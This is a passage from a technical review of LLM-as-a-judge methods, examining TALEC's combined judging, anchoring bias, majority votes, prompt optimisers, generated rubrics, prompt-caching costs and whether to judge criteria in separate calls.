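Another factor is whether the model has anything to check its answer against on the second look. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied models that revise their answers after a judge's feedback, and included a control in which they had to revise without any feedback. On tasks where the models had no evidence to recheck, the pressure to revise did more damage than anything else in the study. Formatting tasks were different because a model can reread the instruction and compare its answer with it. A TALEC judge can likewise reread the question to see whether the answer left out the price,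 but it can't determine by rereading whether a claim about an engine is true. That may be why completeness improved so much, but it doesn't explain why the judge also wrongly flagged fewer answers as incorrect.

### The missing controls

Zhang and colleagues compared combined judging only with a single few-shot call. The combined version differs in several ways at once: it includes a judgment without examples, uses three calls instead of one, and gives the judge a second look at the case.

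It may also have used a different version of GPT-4, because TALEC chose the version by prompt length and the final call has the longest prompt. The paper doesn't report which version handled which call. A few more runs on the same test data would separate these explanations:

| Control run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The zero-shot judge alone | Whether the examples help with this label at all |
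| The majority verdict of three few-shot calls | How much comes from extra calls |
| A final call with two few-shot answers | Whether the zero-shot answer adds anything to a second look |
| A single few-shot call on the final call's model | How much comes from the model version |

The most important omission is the zero-shot judge alone. If Zhang and colleagues are right that examples don't help with incorrect answers, the zero-shot judge might do as well on that label as all three calls together, and the combination would mostly be correcting errors that the examples introduced.

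Extra calls could also account for a good part of the gain. In Lail and Markham (2026), *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each question and was counted as right only if it gave the best one the highest score. With one call per answer, it was right 71.7% of the time. Averaging eight calls with the same prompt raised this to 81.5%, and three calls gave about 70% of that increase. Even with the temperature set to zero, eight calls beat one by 4.6 points, because the output still varied.

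Some of that gain came from having fewer ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of cases. Three yes-or-no verdicts can't tie, so TALEC would probably gain less from repetition. But Lail and Markham also tried adding one scored example to the prompt, which raised accuracy by one or two points with a single call and by almost nothing with eight calls. Examples and extra calls can therefore produce some of the same gain, and a comparison that changes both the prompts and the number of calls can't show which change helped.

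*MADIAVE* (2025) properly controls for the number of calls, although its task was to infer unstated product attributes. A single GPT-4o answer was right 85.68% of the time. A five-round debate between two agents, which takes ten calls, reached 87.91%. A majority vote over ten separate answers reached 86.69%, so extra calls alone accounted for almost half of the gain from debate.

A developer can estimate the value of extra calls without making many of them. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that two independent calls for each case with a known answer are enough to set upper and lower bounds on how much a majority vote over any number of calls could gain. The two calls show how often the judge is right and how often it contradicts itself. If it almost never contradicts itself, more votes won't help. Running TALEC's few-shot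 judge twice on the test data would have shown whether repetition could plausibly explain a rise in F1 from 0.24 to 0.52.

### How an earlier verdict can mislead the final call

The final call may also follow a wrong earlier verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on company data by having GPT-4.1 sort messaging campaigns into three classes of compliance. In 222 cases that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right class 21.6% of the time when it judged them fresh, but only 11.3% of the time when the prompt included the old label. That prompt also gave an attempt number, so the label may not have caused the whole drop. Merely calling the submission a revision made no difference.

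They then took 219 cases that the classifier had got right and put a false label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, 17 switched to the false one. An instruction to disregard such information prevented the overall loss in accuracy, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still switched. The same instruction failed when GPT-4.1 scored a text from 0 to 5. A low earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without the instruction and by 0.46 with it.

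TALEC can't use such a warning, because its final call is supposed to take the earlier judgments into account. Those judgments also come with reasons, which could make a wrong verdict more persuasive. In one set of Tang and Lin's tests, five models reversed their answers 13 to 36 percentage points more often when an expert's disagreement included a short argument. The prompts also differed in length, so the argument may not account for the whole increase.

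In Tang and Lin's main experiment, five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, and were then told that an expert assistant disagreed. All five lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on a smaller set of questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss.

But the disagreement in these experiments was artificial. The assistant always gave the opposite answer, whether the model had been right or wrong, so its opinion contained no information about the question. Likewise, Kapetanovic and colleagues planted only wrong labels. A reasonably good zero-shot judge disagrees more often when the few-shot judge is wrong, so its disagreement is useful evidence of a mistake. These studies show how easily a final judgment could be swayed, but not whether combined judging does more good than harm.

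A developer could measure this by planting both correct and incorrect earlier verdicts in the final call, since a test with only incorrect ones can be misleading. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted a grader's mistaken claim every time the draft was correct, but it also rejected 160 of 200 true claims. It more likely went with whichever claim matched a labeled field in the prompt than simply deferred to the grader.

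### Letting judges discuss a case

A related approach lets several judges read and criticise one another's verdicts. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had three small models decide whether answers were correct and then revise their verdicts over up to five rounds. Every version of this debate did worse than its strongest member alone. The best version fell short by 0.77 percentage points, and the best mix of different models by 3.29. Laddha and colleagues think a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that was right can adopt another's confident mistake.

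Discussion has worked better for open-ended grading. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), ChatEval, a system whose agents look at different qualities of an answer, improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16% over a single judge. TALEC falls somewhere between open-ended grading and the task in *SLMJury*, where the judges were given the correct answer. Its labels are yes-or-no, but judges can still disagree about faults like stiffness.

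Discussion can also hide errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of debate brought limited gains in accuracy but made all the models agree on a wrong answer more often. A company that sends only disputed cases to a human would then miss more of the errors. TALEC avoids this problem if the developer saves the two independent verdicts, since these show which cases were disputed.

A developer could also use those saved verdicts to decide when to make the final call. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides only the cases where their labels differ. TALEC could similarly skip the final call whenever the zero-shot and few-shot verdicts agree. Verdicts that agree are more likely to be right, so by Tang and Lin's rule, reviewing them again is more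 likely to do harm. Errors that appear in both verdicts would go uncorrected, and a developer would have to check a sample of the agreed cases by hand to find out how common they are.

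## Majority votes, prompt optimisers and rules drawn from examples

A majority vote, written in a few lines of code, could replace TALEC's final model call. The developer collects a verdict from each of three prompts and keeps the most frequent one. No model rereads the verdicts, so a persuasive mistake can't sway the result, but no model checks the reasons against the case either.

Omar and colleagues compared zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts with a majority vote over the three verdicts, using 18 models and 20 datasets. Each model judged only the kinds of data it could read, which gave 201 pairs of judge and dataset. All prompts contained the task definition and the annotation guidelines. The few-shot prompt added five random examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt had the model reason before answering.

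### Replacing one human annotator

For each pair, they tested whether the judge could replace one human annotator without a material loss of agreement. The test has four steps:

1. Draw 300 items at random from the 300 test items, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, R_h.
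3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's and calculate alpha again, R_m.
4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

The last term is the allowed loss, which is a tenth of the humans' disagreement. If human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The computer repeats the steps 300 times (a bootstrap), and the judge passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the runs. A judge with a good average can still fail if its result depends too much on which items are drawn.

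The test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong. One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, also has reference labels, so the test results could be compared with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The table shows how often judges passed with each method:

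| Judge | Datasets | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 judges | 201 pairs | 37.3% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 65% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 29% | 24% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

The vote passed in 83 pairs, eight more than the zero-shot prompt. Adding examples helped one strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on 16 datasets instead of 13, but the same kind of few-shot prompt hurt another, GPT-5.6 Luna, which passed on 5 instead of 7. The percentages for single models are based on few datasets, and Qwen's drop from 33% to 17% is a difference of one dataset.

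A vote also takes three calls, while the other methods take one. Omar and colleagues didn't include a vote over three runs of the same prompt, so some of the gain may come from repetition, as it may in TALEC.

### When a vote helps

Suppose three prompts each judge ten cases and each makes two mistakes. If the six mistakes fall on six different cases, the other two prompts outvote each mistake and the vote gets all ten right. If all three prompts fail on the same two cases, the vote gets eight right, no better than one prompt. If a different pair of prompts fails on each of three cases, the vote gets only seven right.

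If three prompts each give the right yes-or-no verdict with probability p, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 0.896. For the vote to beat the best single prompt, the prompts also need to be about equally good. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than using the best prompt alone.

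Omar and colleagues' results include both situations. When Gemini 3.7 Flash rated the quality of prompts, alpha with its labels included in the panel was 0.36 or 0.37 for each single prompt but 0.42 for the vote, so the prompts must have led to partly different mistakes. On a dataset about the intensity of loneliness, the few-shot prompt was the best of the three for all 11 judges. With GPT-5.6 Terra, alpha was 0.59 for the few-shot prompt, 0.32 for zero-shot and 0.38 for chain-of-thought, but only 0.39 for the vote. The two prompts without examples probably led to the same mistakes and outvoted the few-shot prompt.

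Even different models share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation ρ, n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so 2.2 votes from nine judges imply a ρ of about 0.39. Three judges with that correlation would be worth 1.7 votes. Three prompts for one model are probably worth less, because they share all of the model's gaps in knowledge.

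Omar and colleagues also counted the pairs in which a judge passed with at least one prompting method, and got 95 of 201, or 47.3%. This overstates how well the judges did, because each had several chances to pass. A judge exactly at the limit of what the test tolerates has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt by luck, and four independent attempts would raise that to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The attempts here use the same model and the same items, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. A developer who picks the best prompt should check it on separate cases, as TALEC's developers did.

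### Letting a program search for the prompt

A prompt optimiser automates this choice and also writes the candidate prompts. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper about a programming assistant, describes the loop that most optimisers use. They propose new prompts, score each on a small batch of labelled cases, keep the best and repeat.

For the refusal judge, a developer might supply 100 answers that staff have labelled. The judge grades 20 of them with the current prompt. A second model reads the ones the judge got wrong, perhaps several "it depends" answers that it flagged as refusals, and rewrites the prompt's definition of a refusal. If the new prompt scores better on labelled cases, it replaces the old one.

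Optimisers differ mainly in what they change and what information they use to change it. OPRO shows the second model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. ProTeGi first has that model critique the current prompt based on cases it failed. GEPA also works from failed cases, but it keeps several prompts that each do best on different cases, so a prompt that handles a rare fault well can be kept even if its average score is mediocre. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples together.

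A search over examples alone doesn't need a second model. The program can draw sets of three examples at random and keep the set with the best score, or start from a good set and swap one example at a time.

In 2024, most research was about rewriting instructions. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared the two approaches on a collection of hard reasoning and language tasks. Each search could score 32 candidates, and the examples were answers that the model itself had got right. These are the average accuracies for Google's PaLM 2:

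| Instruction | No examples | Three random examples | Three examples found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| Rewritten by ProTeGi | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

Searching for examples helped more than rewriting the instruction, and doing both helped most. Doing both took two searches and so twice the budget, but splitting one budget of 32 between instructions and examples also beat using it all on either. Optimised instructions lost more of their advantage on new cases than optimised examples did. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and the original instruction, three examples found by random search reached 83.3%, while putting all the available examples in the prompt reached 80.4%.

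The original instruction was just "Let's think step by step." I expect a smaller gap for judges, because a judge prompt that already defines the fault leaves less for examples to add.

Adding three examples to a prompt can bring much of the improvement that an optimiser achieves. In *PrefPO* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 0.713 over nine tasks with a zero-shot prompt and 0.829 with three examples that included reasoning. GEPA reached 0.870, and the paper's own optimiser, PrefPO, reached 0.875. PrefPO was the best optimiser on four tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two.

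The results for judges are mixed. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of a reviewer model that checks another model's use of software tools. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on requests where a tool was relevant and from 87.6% to 90.4% where none was. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, mostly through the addition of detailed error criteria and checklists.

GEPA didn't add any passes in Omar and colleagues' experiments, which used it only with open-weight models. With those models, 18.8% of pairs passed with GEPA and 19.8% with chain-of-thought. Those percentages fit 19 and 20 passes out of 101, so the methods were practically tied.

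This is probably because GEPA's search often found nothing better than the prompt it started with and kept that prompt. In the full results, 43 of its 72 scores on the text datasets equal the zero-shot score to two decimals. When GEPA did change the prompt, the score could rise or fall sharply. Llama-3.1-8B's alpha on the loneliness dataset rose from 0.29 to 0.58, still too far below the human 0.90 to count as a pass. On a dataset about abusive messages, the same model's alpha fell from 0.43 to 0.09.

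### When the cases change

An optimiser fits a prompt to past cases, but a company's cases change over time. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated this with judges that scored a shopping chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. The 500 replies arrived in a stream, and the optimiser ran six times, each time using only the cases that had arrived by then. After reply 214, the typical human score changed abruptly.

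One optimiser rewrote only the scoring rules. A stronger model read recent cases and wrote twelve new versions, and the best one replaced the old rules if it improved the score. Another optimiser changed only the examples. The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error, compared with a fixed prompt, in one of the three types of stream. The settings differ between the two judges, so the numbers are comparable only within each judge.

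| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after it | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rules | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new examples | 10.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and then new examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rules | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, new examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples (SIMBA) | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |

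Rewritten rules worked very well until the cases changed, when they made both judges perform worse than with the original prompt. The gains from examples shrank much less, although with GPT-5.4-nano they were small to begin with. Methods that changed both instructions and examples kept a good part of their gains with both judges.

Kleinkop and colleagues think the rules had become too specialised but didn't show that this was the cause. Each number is the median of only three streams, and the optimiser received a correct human score for every reply at once, which no company can count on. Their faster variant, which ran the optimiser as soon as recent errors passed a threshold, lowered the rule-writing method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 points.

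### Turning examples into rules

Rules are attractive because they are short and give the judge no format to copy. Staff can also read and correct them. The insurance example from the refusal prompt, in which the customer learns that most drivers pay between 400 and 900 euros, could become this rule:

> An answer that says "it depends" is not a refusal if it also gives a usable range.

The rule covers fuel consumption and repair costs as well as insurance, but it doesn't show what "usable" means. A customer can use a range of 400 to 900 euros, but probably not one of 100 to 5,000. The judge could infer something about this from the example, but with only the rule it has to guess. Whoever wrote the rule also decided that the range was what made the answer acceptable. The staff who graded the answer may have cared more that it named age and region, but nobody can check this without the original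 case.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, tested rules on tables of data, with tasks such as predicting from a person's details whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars. Their method, InsightTab, uses a decision tree to group similar labelled rows, and GPT-4 writes rules for each group. The prompt combines these rules with the rows that are easiest to classify. The model then tries some hard rows, and GPT-4 writes more rules for the ones the model gets wrong.

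With Mistral-7B, every method Yuan and colleagues compared improved up to 16 examples and then declined. The decline was milder for the methods that added rules. They suggest that too many examples tie the model to particular cases, while rules give it something general to apply.

However, the rules worked badly on their own. Removing the examples and keeping the rules cut Mistral's average F1 over nine datasets from 64.1% to 28.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 62.6% to 40.0%. Skipping the grouping step makes the rules worse, and Mistral's score then fell to 32.0% even with the examples kept. A competing method with examples and no rules averaged 55.6% across several training sizes, so poor rules may be worse than none. Both models are old, and stronger ones may do better with rules alone.

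Instructions written by a prompt optimiser can contain examples as well as rules. In one of Wan and colleagues' tasks, putting adjectives in the right order, ProTeGi had copied several solved cases into the instruction it was supposed to improve. The full instruction scored 84.5%, the copied cases alone scored 80.5%, and the rules alone scored 71.0%.

Unusual house rules may be the hardest to extract from examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) condensed large sets of examples into short texts, which often worked as well as the examples. The short texts consistently did worse on a task about ambiguous pronouns, and the paper speculates that models find it especially hard to derive rules that go against common sense. TALEC's ban on external links is such a rule. A model that summarised the graded cases might attribute the low scores to something more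 plausible, such as poor sources. A developer who replaces cases with rules should keep the cases and check that the judge still grades them correctly.

### Writing a rubric for each question

A company can also have a model write new criteria for every question. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, did this with HealthBench, a set of health questions for which doctors have written detailed scoring criteria, or rubrics. For each new question, the system retrieved the 20 most similar questions with their rubrics, and Qwen3-14B used them as examples to write a new rubric. The judge that applied the new rubric was given no examples.

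A judge scored answers to 300 questions, once with the doctors' criteria and once with the generated ones. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model wrote rubrics without examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with retrieved ones. The generated rubrics missed 56.4% of the doctors' criteria when written without examples and 41.2% when written with retrieved ones.

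One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The doctors' rubric covered what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first and how to slow heavy bleeding after the birth. Without examples, the model wrote mostly general criteria, such as recommending a transfer and not playing down the urgency. With retrieved rubrics, it added practical steps, such as monitoring mother and baby while waiting for transport, but still left out the cord and the bleeding.

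It also gave an answer 10 points for stressing the transfer and deducted 10 for not stressing it, so this one piece of advice made a 20-point difference. Such overlaps were more common with retrieved rubrics as examples than with no examples, so somebody would have to merge duplicate criteria before using the scores.

### Turning the judge into code

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) went further and replaced the judge with ordinary programs. Claude Opus 4.6 saw ten sample cases from each dataset and wrote 80 Python programs that score answers by features such as topic drift. The system kept the programs that did best on 500 labelled cases, fewer than twenty in all, and combined their votes, weighted by each program's estimated accuracy.

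On five datasets of paired answers, the programs chose the preferred answer 78.1% of the time. This was about as often as a judge model with 13 billion parameters, and the programs ran 47 times as fast. The best LLM judge, GPT-5, reached 85.7%. Programs like these can count words and compare vocabulary, but they would struggle to detect that an answer about brake fluid omits the price.

Disagreement among the programs indicates which cases they can't judge reliably, so Huang and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases to an LLM judge. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the combination was 5 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and handled 2.9 times as many cases per second.

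## Fitting criteria and examples into the context window

A developer who keeps the original examples, instead of replacing them with rules or code, has to send them to the judge again with every case. The length of one call, in tokens, is

I + k × L + x + A

The total length I + kL + x + A must fit in the context window, where I is the length of the instructions, k is the number of examples, L is the length of one example, x is the length of the case, and A is the room left for the answer.

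Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens, the case to be judged 1,200 and each example 600. The input is then 1,700 tokens without examples, 4,700 with five and 31,700 with fifty. For 10,000 judgments, the input totals 17 million, 47 million and 317 million tokens.

With five examples, TALEC's combined judging uses a zero-shot call of 1,700 input tokens, a few-shot call of 4,700, and a final call of 5,100, which also contains the two earlier judgments. The total is 11,500 input tokens per case, about two and a half times as many as the few-shot call alone. Judging 10,000 cases takes 115 million.

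### Prompt caching

Most of these tokens are the same in every call. With prompt caching, a provider can store a language model's calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works because the calculations for any part of a prompt depend only on that part and the text before it. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal price, and caching reduces waiting time by up to 80%.

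Discounts for cached input have grown. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists prices from early January 2026, when cached input cost half the normal price with the older GPT-4o and a tenth with GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists it at a twentieth of the normal price with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in December 2026, and a fortieth with Claude Fable 5.2. Storing the text costs 25% more than normal input, but caching still saves money from the second call if that call comes within five minutes, before the stored text expires. Each reuse restarts the five minutes at no extra charge.

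The table shows what 10,000 cases would cost with Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These costs are for calls made close enough together that the cache doesn't expire.

| Judge | Input tokens per case | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1,700 | $54 | $54 |
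| Five fixed examples | 4,700 | $114 | $48 |
| Fifty fixed examples | 31,700 | $654 | $75 |
| Three calls, five fixed examples | 11,500 | $290 | $157 |

Caching doesn't reduce the zero-shot judge's cost because its 500 tokens of instructions fall just short of the 512 that this model requires for caching. Adding a sentence or two to the definition would lower the cost to about $45. With caching, five examples add only a few dollars, and most of the remaining cost comes from the cases and the judgments.

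Caching only covers the part of the prompt that stays identical from the first token onwards, so the examples have to come before the case. Retrieving new examples for each case, or shuffling them for every call, loses most of the saving because the prompt then changes right after the instructions. Five retrieved examples would cost the full $114, which is more than fifty fixed examples would cost. A developer who wants some retrieved examples can put them after a fixed set, which then stays in the cache.

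Two mistakes can also cancel the saving. Anthropic lets developers mark where the cached text ends. If they put the mark after the case, every call stores new text that no later call can use, and the fifty-example judge costs about $813, more than without caching. The other mistake is sending thousands of calls at once, because the cache becomes available only once the first response has started. A program should send one call first and wait for its response to start before sending the rest.

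Prompt caching may reduce waiting time less than cost. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the company's best model, reports that caching a 10,000-token prompt full of examples cut the cost by 86%, but only cut the wait for the first token from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds.

### Context windows then and now

Zhang and colleagues had a more basic problem than cost, because their examples might not fit in the context window. A single article-writing example could take 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and every label needed its own examples. If each of the eight labels for title generation had four examples of that length, the 32 examples would take 48,000 to 64,000 tokens, not counting the instructions or the case.

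TALEC used three versions of GPT-4 with very different context windows. The table shows how many 2,000-token examples could fit in each window, with 3,000 tokens set aside for the instructions, the case and the answer. The last row uses GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens.

| Model | Context window | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 8,192 | 2 |
| gpt-4-32k-0613 | 32,768 | 14 |
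| gpt-4-0125-preview | 128,000 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 459 |

Only the newest of the three GPT-4 versions had a context window large enough for all 32 examples. The four examples for one label would fit easily in the 32,768-token window, which is one reason TALEC judges each label separately. In late 2026, all 32 would take about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's window.

Even with larger windows, long prompts can be expensive and slow. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Companies that run a small judge on their own hardware can still reach the window's limit. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) gave a Qwen3-8B judge a 32,000-token window and a description of what each score means. At 1,500 tokens per description, only 20 fit. With caching switched off, each judgment took 0.11 seconds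 with two descriptions and 1.24 seconds with 20.

Even when a prompt fits in the context window, the judge may fail to apply some of its instructions, or let its verdict on one criterion influence the next.

### Criteria division

Zhang and colleagues call their solution criteria division. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a separate prompt for each label, with only that label's definition and examples.
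2. A program sends the case to the judge once for each label.
3. Each call returns reasons and a verdict on whether that fault is present.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a score of 0, 1 or 2.

They compared this with a joint call, which put all the definitions and examples in one prompt. The separate calls were ordinary few-shot calls, without combined judging. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores.

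| Task | Separate, test | Joint, test | Separate, eval | Joint, eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.9693 | 0.2905 | 0.9579 | 0.3735 |
| Search questions | 0.8487 | 0.4691 | 0.8263 | 0.6890 |
| Title generation | 0.9006 | 0.4296 | 0.9207 | 0.3763 |
| Knowledge questions | 0.5063 | 0.4251 | 0.4945 | 0.5398 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the joint call did better on knowledge questions, but it did so only on the "eval" data. They again blame copied formats for the errors on "incorrect answer", since the separate prompts had more uniform examples. On the "eval" data, the separate calls found 13 of the 14 incorrect answers and raised 23 false alarms, while the joint call found 8 and raised 6. Because an incorrect answer is a serious fault, the separate calls' extra false alarms could explain the joint call's small lead.

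On the other tasks, the joint call either missed most errors or flagged far too many. In sentiment analysis, it found only 6 of the 51 incorrect answers in the test data, while the separate calls found 45. On search questions, the published precision and recall imply that it reported each of the seven faults in 29 to 36 of the 121 answers, although each fault was present in only 2 to 17. These reports included 26 false alarms for external links, which are about the easiest fault to spot.

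The similar totals suggest that about thirty answers were marked with almost every fault on the list. The judge may have written "fault present" for one label and then repeated the pattern for the rest, or a program may have misread the judge's output. The paper doesn't discuss these numbers. The joint prompt was also much longer, so it may have gone to a different version of GPT-4. The table is therefore good evidence that this joint call worked badly, but it probably overstates what criteria division would gain over a well-made joint call.

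### What separate calls cost

Using a separate prompt for each of ten labels takes ten times as many calls, which matches the tenfold increase in cost that Zhang and colleagues give, but the number of tokens may grow much less. Suppose each label has five examples. A joint prompt then holds fifty examples and takes 31,700 tokens, ignoring the extra definitions. Ten separate prompts of 4,700 tokens take 47,000, about one and a half times as many, because each example still appears once and only the general instructions and the case are repeated. The number of tokens would grow tenfold if the prompts had no examples, or if the same few examples served all ten labels.

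If the judge writes 200 tokens about each label, judging 10,000 cases with Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $834 when one call covers all the labels and $1,140 when each label gets its own call. With caching, the costs are $255 and $475. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran several current judges both ways, without examples, and also report that separate calls increase the cost by a much smaller factor than the number of requests.

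### Shorter prompts or fewer decisions?

Criteria division changes two things at once. It removes the other labels' examples from the prompt, and it leaves the judge with only one decision to make. Zhang and colleagues tested short prompts with one decision and long prompts with many, but neither of the other two combinations:

| | One label per call | All labels in one call |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the examples needed for one label** | TALEC's separate calls | Not possible, except without any examples |
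| **Examples for all labels** | Not tested | TALEC's joint call |

A developer could measure the harm from the extra text by having the judge decide one label with all the examples in its prompt. They could measure the harm from the extra decisions by having the judge decide all the labels in one call without examples, then comparing the results with those from separate calls that also have no examples.

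Several studies from 2026 made the second comparison. Their joint prompts list criteria but include no graded examples, so they are only slightly longer than the separate prompts, and any difference comes mainly from the number of decisions.

One reason to expect a difference is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper presenting a software framework for LLM judges, gives this as a reason to make a separate call for each criterion.

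Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, had two models check whether answers followed detailed instructions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria an answer met and its accuracy on criteria the answer didn't meet.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call, with reasons | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
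| Whole checklist, with reasons | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Whole checklist, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call gained 7 to 12 points. For GPT-4.1, this helped more than asking for reasons did. Using separate calls and asking for reasons also made judges agree more. On another set of answers, three judges' scores spread over 25 points when they gave verdicts without reasons on whole checklists, and over 12 points when they judged each criterion separately and gave reasons.

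However, the way Pan and colleagues built their test set favours separate calls. They had four models judge whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and their unanimous verdicts became the correct labels for 2,034 of the 3,486 test items. The set therefore contains only criteria on which the models disagreed when judging them jointly, and most of its labels come from separate judging. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so the labels are reasonable, but the true advantage of separate calls is probably smaller than in the table.

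### The length of the case

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave six models between one and five criteria per call. They used human labels and two kinds of material: research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and transcripts of AI agents working on software, averaging 49,400 tokens.

On the reports, judging four criteria per call instead of one made little difference. Five models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points of balanced accuracy, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.8. Calls with three criteria did somewhat worse than calls with four, so the effect didn't grow steadily with the number of decisions. On the transcripts, every model lost accuracy with four criteria per call. Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 15.4.

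The extra criteria added only a few lines to these prompts, so longer prompts can't explain the losses. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge has to search the same long transcript for several kinds of evidence at once, scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs. For example, to decide whether an agent read each file before editing it, the judge has to check every edit the agent made.

The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain. The coding sample had about 169 criteria, and if it resembled the full set, the agents had failed only about 29 of them. The score is an average over four categories, and the smallest, planning, had about 18 criteria. If three of those were failures, changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by four points. Noise of this size can't explain a consistent loss of 15 to 30 points across models, but it makes comparisons between individual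 models and batch sizes unreliable.

Given these results, extra decisions alone seem unlikely to explain TALEC's fall in correlation from 0.97 to 0.29. TALEC's answers were mostly closer in length to the reports than to the transcripts, and extra decisions alone did little damage on the reports. They may have hurt GPT-4 more, because TALEC had more labels and GPT-4 was a weaker judge than the models of 2026. But the tens of thousands of tokens of examples, the change of model version or a problem with the output probably contributed a good deal.

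### How criteria influence one another

Judging several criteria in one call can change verdicts without making them less accurate overall. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), judges rated the same answers with one criterion per call and then with up to ten. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. The second figure is lower mainly because a conversation counts as a match only if none of its verdicts change. Ten independent verdicts that each stay the same 88.7% of the time would all stay the same only 30% of the time.

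Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so the changes were not random. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. In one case, a model judged whether reliable evidence supported a short answer about business ethics. When this was the only criterion, the model gave the answer 3 out of 5 and commented that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When the prompt included two other criteria, the score on this one fell to 2, and the model no longer called the idea accurate.

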